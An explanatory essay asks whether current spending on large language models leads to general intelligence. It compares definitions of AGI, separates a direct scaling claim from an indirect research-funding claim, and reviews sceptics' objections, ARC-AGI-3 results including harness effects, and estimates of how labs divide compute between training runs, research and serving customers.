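# Whether Investment in Current AI Research Leads to General Intelligence, and How to Judge Such Claims in Advance

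## What does it mean to say that today's AI spending leads to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on one broad design of AI system, the large language model, and some people expect that spending to lead to AGI. They may mean that today's systems will become generally intelligent as developers enlarge and refine them. Or they may mean that, even if today's systems fall short, the money also pays for the people, computers and experiments that could find a design that succeeds.

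### How the present systems work

A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Programmers show it examples, measure its errors and adjust the connection strengths (its parameters) until the errors shrink, instead of writing its rules themselves. Deep learning is the same procedure with many layers of units, so that later layers can build on patterns that earlier layers detect. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a neural network architecture that relates the words of a passage to one another in parallel instead of working through them one at a time.

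A large language model (LLM) is usually a transformer. Developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then to follow instructions, hold a conversation or solve problems. Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, argues that the need for a new design would not put AGI far off. It lists the main advances: neural networks (1950s), modern deep learning (around 2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots that learn from human feedback (2022), and models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer (2024).

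Scaling means improving a design by giving it more computation, data and parameters without changing it fundamentally. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three uses for the extra computation. Developers can scale pre-training, in which the model learns from text. They can scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which is called inference scaling. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over every later use of the model, but it pays for inference with each query.

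### What would count as general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Its early users were a small group of researchers who wanted the field to aim at thinking machines again after a lean period. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that the meaning has since shifted, and that many people now use the term for intelligence beyond the human level or even for consciousness.

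Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are in use, and they measure different things. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard model of human cognition, weights each at 10%, and counts a total of 100% as AGI. François Chollet, whose ideas underlie the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it.

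Claims about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on September 3, 2026, show why the definition of AGI matters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

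GPT-6 Astra has not been shown to meet the economic definition of general intelligence, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares OpenAI's Charter with the company's own figures for the model, which scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Scores of that size do not establish that Astra meets the definition.

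Astra looks much stronger by Chollet's measure. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard test, which removes that memory so that models from different companies face the same conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not consider even the higher score to amount to AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

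The psychological definition instead depends on scores across ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that was perfect at the other nine abilities would score 90%, so an outstanding result in mathematics or unfamiliar games cannot make up for being unable to store new memories. AGI Society also found that Astra had not been tested directly on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed.

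Before Astra existed, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, that existing AI systems were generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their evidence as a series of tiers: adequate conversation and basic literacy, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and finally revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Frontier LLMs meet all but the top tier, which Chen and colleagues do not require because few humans reach it either.

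More evidence about what AI systems can do may not settle such disputes. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, announced that he and Claude had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk took the announcement as the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that there was still no fully self-driving car, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. The two could disagree even if both accepted the proof. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills out of their definition, so LeCun's objection would count for much less under their definition than under his.

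Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise more formally. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. He could reach no verdict under the economic family because he lacked evidence that the systems were replacing labour. The pattern matches what happens with Astra, although Astra is newer than his evidence. The particular verdicts carry limited weight because he chose and scored the definitions alone.

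No one can judge a forecast that today's AI spending will lead to AGI unless it comes with a test for AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose one possible test. They divide cognition into ten faculties, give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each one. They concede that some faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests.

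### The direct claim and the indirect claim

The direct claim is that today's designs, meaning the architecture and training method together, will become AGI if they are scaled and refined. For this to be true, scaling and refining them must be able to produce every ability that the chosen definition of AGI requires, and must do so before money, chips, electricity or data run out.

The direct claim would be refuted if an ability stayed flat however large the systems grew or, for practical purposes, if it kept improving but at a price nobody could pay. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* quotes an argument about price that the philosopher Toby Ord made in October 2025. He estimated that a gain equal to one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, and that scaling it up this way had been affordable only while it was a tiny part of the training bill. Stronger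 models have appeared since, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI attributes one of them, Astra, to advances in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate covers only reinforcement learning, so it cannot refute the direct claim on its own.

A defender can also protect the direct claim from refutation by defining "refined" too broadly. The reasoning models of 2024 combined an existing architecture with more reinforcement learning. If a new kind of memory and then a new learning rule also count as refinements, no discovery could show that the present design was insufficient. Anyone who makes the direct claim should say in advance which changes would count as a different design.

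The indirect claim is that today's investment funds the research that would find a successor design if today's designs fall short. A successor design is a new architecture or training method that would replace LLM-based systems or change them substantially. This claim depends on more conditions than the direct one. A successor has to exist and be discoverable, some of the money has to reach work that could discover it, through research budgets or through computers and trained people that other projects can use, and the funding has to last long enough.

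The indirect claim also means that a successor design is more likely to be discovered by a given date with today's spending than without it. If a university group found the successor on old equipment, using ideas that did not come from the boom, the result would be AGI, but the investment would not have led to it. To refute the indirect claim, a critic would have to show that the spending does not change the chance of discovery, or that it lowers the chance by drawing researchers away from other lines of work.

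Refuting the direct claim does not refute the indirect one. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that LLMs lack properties AGI would need, and that current progress is therefore no good evidence that AGI is near. That conclusion follows only if progress on LLMs does nothing to bring other designs closer, which believers in the indirect claim deny.

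Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives today's designs a 40% chance of becoming AGI by 2040, and thinks that if they fail, a successor has a 25% chance of doing so by the same date. The total is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%. If someone then showed that LLMs can never become AGI, the total would drop to 25%, which is still well above zero. That 25% could then fall if investors lost confidence and stopped funding research, or rise if researchers abandoned LLMs and looked elsewhere. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

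This resilience becomes a weakness when the claim has no date and no mechanism. Suppose 2035 arrives without AGI. Someone who holds only that today's spending will lead there eventually, by some route, can reply that the research is still going on, and can say the same in 2045. In a discussion under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one contributor advises people who keep postponing a prediction to rebuild the case from fundamentals each time, accepting that they may reach the same answer. That is sensible, but it still leaves believers to judge their own claim.

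A testable version of the claim would be that by the end of 2032, researchers using computers that companies built for LLMs will produce a different design that beats LLMs on a named test at equal cost. It would count against the claim if no such design appeared by then, or if the design came from people who never used those computers.

### Investment as a cause and investment as a sign

People also treat the investment itself as evidence about AGI. In a late 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor asked whether people who expected AGI soon would change their minds if AI turned out to be a financial bubble, with asset prices far above what long-term fundamentals justify, and the bubble burst. Someone replied that money is an input to AGI, because it buys chips, training runs and salaries, but may also be an indicator of AGI, because investors who pay high prices may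 know something about where the technology is going.

Investment can cause progress regardless of what investors believe, since a data centre built because of mistaken optimism runs experiments as well as any other. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues that AI progress depends on rapid growth in computing and algorithmic ideas, which in turn depends on rapid growth in investment and in the number of people entering the field, so a crash would slow all of it. The argument applies to both claims, since scaling and the search for alternatives each need money. How strongly it supports the indirect claim depends on how much of the money reaches research into other designs, which the forum contributors disagreed about.

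Investment is much harder to interpret as a sign that general intelligence is coming. Shareholders can pay high prices because they expect large profits, and be right, without having any view on AGI. A reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* notes that more powerful models could be enormously valuable just by making office workers more productive, even if they couldn't do all human labour.

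Interest rates look like a more direct signal. If people expected AI to make them far richer, they would have less reason to save today, and even less if they expected it to kill them. Lenders would then demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI is probably far off or markets are badly wrong about it, but the data can't show which. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds the objection that economic growth is not a single thing, which weakens the inference from faster growth to higher rates.

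Prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with whether AGI is possible. Examples in the forum exchange included export controls on rare earths, trouble at TSMC (the Taiwanese chip manufacturer), slightly weak sales, and one struggling company giving up on LLMs. How much a crash should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a crash has a 50% chance when AGI is far off and a 40% chance when it is near, the ratio is 1.25, and a person who began evenly divided should end up only about 56% confident that AGI is far off. Evidence that the crash followed from a specific technical failure would justify a bigger change, but because of the failure rather than the crash.

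The dot-com crash of 2000 is a useful comparison. Fortune (2025) names higher interest rates and a recession that began in Japan as triggers, and weak business models as the deeper problem. Pets.com, for instance, spent $300 million in 268 days and went bankrupt. The crash mostly showed which companies could make money, and was a poor guide to the future of the internet. Amazon's shares fell 92% between 2000 and 2002, but it later took a huge share of retail.

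Another check, which the forum reply also raised, is whether someone interprets price changes consistently. If a collapse in prices should make AGI seem further away, a surge should make it seem nearer. Likewise, someone who would dismiss a crash as noise should not cite the boom as proof.

### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

When direct evidence is this ambiguous, forecasters turn to past cases, using terms that a building job can illustrate. A builder says she is 90% sure she will finish a kitchen in four weeks, but she finished only 6 of her last 20 kitchens on time. The base rate is how often something happened in comparable cases, here 30%. The reference class is the set of cases chosen for comparison. People can disagree about whether it should include all her kitchens, every builder's kitchens in the town, or only kitchens in old houses with bad wiring, and each choice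 has its own base rate. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match results. If she has said "90% sure" about 50 jobs and finished 45 on time, she is well calibrated. If she finished only 25 on time, she is overconfident, though one late kitchen would not have been enough to show it.

Choosing the reference class is usually the hard part with AGI. The commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from the premise that any single decade, out of all possible decades, has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence. That class includes decades when there were no computers and nobody was trying to build it. Decades in which companies spent on AI at the present scale would be a closer comparison, but there is at most one, and it has not finished.

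## Do today's AI designs fall short of general intelligence?

Critics of the direct claim often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Just over half (53%) were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. The 76% is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, who may hold stronger views than the rest. The panel behind the survey worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that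 reason before they answer were new.

The result is often exaggerated. Landymore's Futurism article, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, presents it as a verdict on the industry's spending. AAAI asked a narrower question, about scaling. A researcher who expects scaling to fail can still expect LLMs to succeed if the way they learn changes, or think the data centres are worth building either way. In one respect the question was broader than is usually reported, because "current AI approaches" covers every method now in use, not just LLMs.

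Some of the people who built the present systems also expect more from new ideas than from size. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped show the power of scaling in 2012, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to research, "just with big computers". In March 2026 Sam Altman bet that there was another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an earlier design that read text one word at a time).

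The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes an abridged version of Altman's remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He treats it as a retreat, because fourteen months earlier Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus had argued in 2022 that scaling LLMs would not produce AGI and that the field needed new architectures. His reading goes further than Altman's words, because a much better architecture may exist even if the present one would also reach AGI, only later or at greater cost. Still, the remark makes it hard to claim that only outsiders expect large gains from a different architecture.

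### What the sceptics think is missing

An LLM's parameters stop changing when its developer finishes training it. The model can use any text in its input, including notes from earlier in the same job, but its conversations don't change the model itself. A new employee, by contrast, is usually far more useful after six months than in the first week. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that one could deny that LLMs learn at all in the way animals do, since developers train them on the products of human learning and then freeze them. Continued training doesn't easily fix this, because new changes to the parameters can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

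Many people looking for an alternative to LLMs turn to a purer form of reinforcement learning than LLM developers use. The system would learn from the consequences of its own actions, without human-selected examples. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of the basic algorithms, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s, and scientists later realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same one. Sutton also argues, in what he calls the Bitter Lesson, that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. This isn't an argument for LLMs in particular, because learning by trial and error can use more computation as readily as learning from text can.

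A second complaint is that the systems need too many examples, which LeCun illustrates by comparing them with teenage drivers. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet its cars still sometimes drive inexplicably in circles. Waymo's system isn't an LLM, so the complaint applies to deep learning in general.

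Whether AI models need more data than people to learn a new task depends on what one counts. Once trained, a model can learn a new task from very few examples. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could solve abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. Defenders count only the examples of the new task, while sceptics count all the text the model was trained on. People also bring a good deal to a new task from evolution and childhood, and there is no agreed way to compare that with a training set.

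Yann LeCun's objection concerns the physical world. While chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". An LLM predicts individual words, and comparable image models predict individual pixels. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract description without the unimportant detail, then makes predictions about that description. A second system would act, learn from the results and apply what it learned to other situations. The aim is a world model, which would let a system predict an action's effects before taking it. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, moved unfamiliar objects on command, but this kind of planning currently works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

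AAAI's chapter on embodied AI makes the related argument that text lacks much of common sense, because writers leave out what every reader already knows, and that watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. A passive observer typically learns which things occur together, whereas a system that acts can test what causes what. The chapter adds that a body is sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary. An LLM can also act and see the consequences without a body when it writes a program, runs it and reads the error message.

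PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. This weakens the claim that models from the big AI companies can't handle physical objects at all. But sorting parts is one repetitive job, and LeCun's objection is about how quickly a system can learn a new one.

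The last obstacle is solving new kinds of problems, which François Chollet emphasises most. A model trained on thousands of variants of a problem can solve the next variant and still fail at a new kind of problem, and a test made of familiar problems won't reveal this weakness. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the focus on ever-larger models blurred the distinction between memorised skill and general intelligence. Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder also reports that his laboratory, Ndea, wants to build a system that assembles solutions from a library of reusable abstractions and adds to the library as it solves more problems.

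*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) gives a general reason to be wary of lists of what today's AI designs cannot do. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who was about to join Anthropic, had once been fairly sure that next-word prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he was wrong. By March 2025 he could list other supposed limits that models had already partly crossed. One was that an LLM could never do better than its training examples, but models trained on weak players' chess games learned to play at a higher level than any of those games. Another was that an LLM could reason only a fixed number of steps ahead, which stopped being much of a limit once models wrote out their intermediate steps.

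Carlini pointed out that physics explains why no tower or balloon will reach the moon, but that nobody has a similar law for the limits of LLMs. He still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of LLMs becoming AGI, though he admitted he had no idea what. He thought that AGI within three years and a five-year plateau were both possible. He asked sceptics to say in advance what LLMs would have to do to change their minds.

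### What the ARC tests have measured

Chollet came closer to doing that than most, because he built a series of tests around the weakness he describes. The first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, used static puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new case. The more expensive version of o3 scored about 87% on these puzzles. In the 2025 contest on a harder second version, the best of 1,455 teams reached 24%, according to ARC Prize.

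The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the static puzzles with games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major change of format since 2019. Players have to work out the goal for themselves and apply what they learn to harder levels. At the launch on March 25, 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. Around then, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI. He set this criterion while AI scores were still below 1%, so he could not have chosen it to fit a later result.

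The rapid improvement took a little over five months. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% with fuller memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing down the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. A model from an LLM company thus did something close to what LeCun and Chollet say a system needs to do.

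The gap between the two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the other also compresses long histories so that they still fit in the model's context window. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. On the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum, and the maximum setting was cheaper because the model wasted fewer moves.

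OpenAI had run into the harness problem a few weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. With the official harness, no frontier model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol finished all six levels with retained reasoning and compression switched on. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the episode suggests that what looked like an inability to handle novelty was partly caused by the model forgetting the previous few minutes.

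The harness also complicates the comparison between models. In an online discussion of the Astra result, a commenter called intenex complained that the scorecard listed Sol at 7.8%, and estimated that Sol would have reached about 30% with the harness that gave Astra 99.9%. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% therefore exaggerates the advance. The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% without that harness, or from roughly 30% to 99.9% with it. Both gains are very large for models released so close together.

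How much this weakens Chollet's case depends partly on how Astra learned to play. *ARC-AGI-3*, the 2026 paper that introduced the test, warns that even careful static tests become vulnerable once developers expand their training data to target them. Interactive games are harder to prepare for, and ARC Prize scored Astra on unpublished games. But a company can still build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. If OpenAI did that, some of Astra's score reflects practice at this type of game. Testing Astra on an unfamiliar task that looks nothing like a turn-based puzzle would help show whether its ability extends further.

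Efficiency is also central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Astra matches people in the number of moves but uses far more energy and money. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a human brain working for a 90-minute session costs $0.006, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The second figure is a commercial price for the full test, so the ratio means little, but the gap is too large for differences in accounting to explain.

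Two of the obstacles, embodiment and continual learning, lie mostly outside what ARC-AGI-3 measures. Nothing in it requires a body. Astra learns within a game by keeping notes and a record of its reasoning, but the test is too short to show whether a system could keep accumulating skill this way over months in a job, where the notes would eventually run to more than it could read. Good enough notes may be all that continual learning requires, but that is an empirical question.

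### When does a refined design become a new one?

Chollet and his critics can each cite the ARC results in their favor because they disagree about what produced them. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by taking V3, an existing LLM, and training it with reinforcement learning on hard problems. Supporters of the direct claim see this as a refinement because R1 is still an LLM, while critics who had said that text prediction would stall see it as an admission that they were right, since the improvement came from something other than predicting more text.

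Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different claims. The first is that pre-training in the style of 2020 would be enough for general intelligence, given more data and computation. Developers stopped relying on that once they put serious effort into reinforcement learning, so the critics have a reasonable case that it was wrong, or at least that nobody wanted to pay to test it. The second is that the LLMs of late 2026, including their reinforcement learning and tools, will be enough. The case against the first claim does little to settle the second. Nor does a survey from early 2025 about "current AI approaches", because those approaches have since changed.

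Software outside the model makes the boundary harder to draw. Astra's best score changed by 37 percentage points depending on the harness, with no change to the model. ARC Prize named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after systems that repeatedly propose, check and revise an answer, and part of those systems' ability comes from the loop. People who have long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning might see the logical notation Astra made for itself as support for their view. Defenders of LLMs can answer that no programmer had to build the symbols in.

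Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons at human level. It is unclear whether they would accept a neural network that invents its own symbols.

Sceptics, too, shift the boundary of what counts as general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that several of the ten requirements for AGI that Marcus set in a bet look more like superintelligence. If the requirements rise as the models improve, today's designs will always fall short, and we learn nothing about them from being told that they do.

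A successor to LLMs might become part of them rather than arrive as a separate rival. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, announced plans at the start of 2025 for very large models that simulate the world. If a future Gemini included such a world model, LeCun could say that LLMs had needed what he proposed, while Google could describe the same change as an improvement to its LLM.

One workable rule is to call a change a refinement if developers can add it to an existing model through further training or outside software, and a new design if they have to start again with a different kind of network. Under this rule, reasoning models, tools and better note-keeping are refinements, and JEPA is a new design. A model whose parameters kept changing as it worked would be harder to classify. Its developer might well start from an ordinary LLM, but would have to replace the practice of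 training a model once and then freezing it, which is one of the most basic features of the present method. How this case is classified matters because, of the four obstacles, continual learning is the one that the results of 2026 have done least to remove.

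## How much of the money pays for research into other designs?

The indirect claim is true only if some of today's spending reaches people who could find a successor to LLMs. The largest spending figures are a poor guide to how much does, because most of the money buys buildings and chips, which their owners use for many purposes.

### From data centres to research

Total AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of world output. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits.

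Dividing a laboratory's research budget by that trillion dollars would be misleading, because capital expenditure is the purchase price of equipment that will run for years, while a laboratory's computing cost is mostly rent for one year's use. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years and rents all of them to one laboratory for $25 billion a year. Dividing the first year's rent by the purchase price gives 25%, even though the laboratory uses every chip, and adding the two figures counts the same machines twice.

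Comparing numbers of chips is safer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025, on owned or rented chips. Measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million, for a total of 6.1 million. Epoch's earlier article put the total operating worldwide at around 16 million if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six. The five laboratories therefore used roughly 38% to 51% of the world's total, though the uncertainty is wider than that range because the estimate for DeepMind alone runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

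The remaining chips serve cloud customers, smaller LLM developers and systems such as Instagram's feed ranking. Some also run models for robotics and biology, where a new design might emerge, but Epoch does not attempt a full breakdown.

The frontier laboratories use much of their computing to answer customers' questions. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch estimates from reported figures that roughly half of that, about $8 billion, went to research and development (R&D). In 2024, R&D took about $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or nearly three quarters, so R&D spending grew in 2025 even as its share fell. Greg Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is enough to raise R&D spending again even if its share keeps falling.

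### What OpenAI's R&D computing paid for

The 2024 figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year and that journalists later saw, so it includes a projection for the final quarter. Epoch AI started from three reported amounts: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research computing "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost across several years' accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion. It then added this $2 billion to the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, and got a total of $5 billion for R&D compute.

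Epoch next estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total of about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs, including those for smaller models, is a little under $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

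The 10% estimate depends more on what GPT-4.5 cost than on the guess about amortization. The highest GPT-4.5 figure would be about a quarter of the $5 billion, and the other models would have to cost as much again for final runs to reach half. If OpenAI spread its research computing over three years, the total becomes $6 billion and the share falls to 8%. If the reported $1 billion was already the whole cost, the share rises to 12%.

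Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. They used two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025 and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. For the final runs, Denain and Wu converted estimates of the arithmetic behind each model into money:

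cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour. Training a model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations would then take about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 each. Denain and Wu repeated this kind of calculation 50,000 times with different utilisation rates and prices. They also matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, because developers pay for the research before the model comes out.

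Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, but this share is probably too low because the R&D total still includes the work on Hailuo. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs and their share of spending.

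These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't claim to learn much from three companies. The narrower finding, that final runs were a minority of R&D spending at all three, seems fairly reliable.

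### Why an experiment need not be a search for a new design

If final runs took 10%, the other 90% that OpenAI spent, about $4.5 billion, includes trial runs of planned models at smaller scales, artificial training data, and models that the company trained and never released. All of that can be work on the next LLM. The 90% also includes basic research, but Epoch has no separate figure for it, so we can't tell how much OpenAI spent looking for new ideas.

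Product-directed research is meant to make the next model better or cheaper, while exploratory research is meant to find out whether something works, with no release depending on the answer. Only part of exploratory research is about successor designs. It also includes, for example, studies of why LLMs invent facts.

Even inside a laboratory, it can be hard to separate research into other designs from work on the current one. A team that only wants to cut the cost of handling long documents might replace part of the transformer and end up with the beginnings of a different architecture. The chip-hours would look the same in the accounts whether the result was a cheaper transformer or a new design.

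The published figures therefore allow very different answers. OpenAI spent $90 million on successor designs in 2024 if they received 2% of the $4.5 billion, and $900 million if they received 20%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the split. Across the industry, the share is above zero, because Meta paid for V-JEPA 2, its version of LeCun's design.

Computing is also only part of what research costs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. The staff figures include employees who aren't researchers. But when someone tests an idea on a small network, their salary may cost far more than the computing, and an estimate based on computing alone would count almost none of that work.

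### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and had $4.6 billion of revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. These figures are more reliable than any available for OpenAI, because Anthropic published a prospectus for its public share sale on October 26, 2026, and companies that list in the United States have to include audited annual accounts in theirs.

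The 2025 total also allows a rough check on Epoch's methods. Epoch had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing that year, including $4.1 billion for R&D. The estimated total was about 7% too low. That is some reason to trust similar estimates for OpenAI, but it tests only the total, and the split between research and serving customers is harder to estimate.

The figures for 2026 are unaudited. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months, more than half of its $34.5 billion of operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A breakdown is available only for the first half of the year, when this spending was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts from that the $2.38 billion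 cost of serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

This residual is a generous estimate of research spending. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it allocates the cost among training, research and serving. The residual may include the cost of employees' routine use of Claude as well as the cost of testing new architectures.

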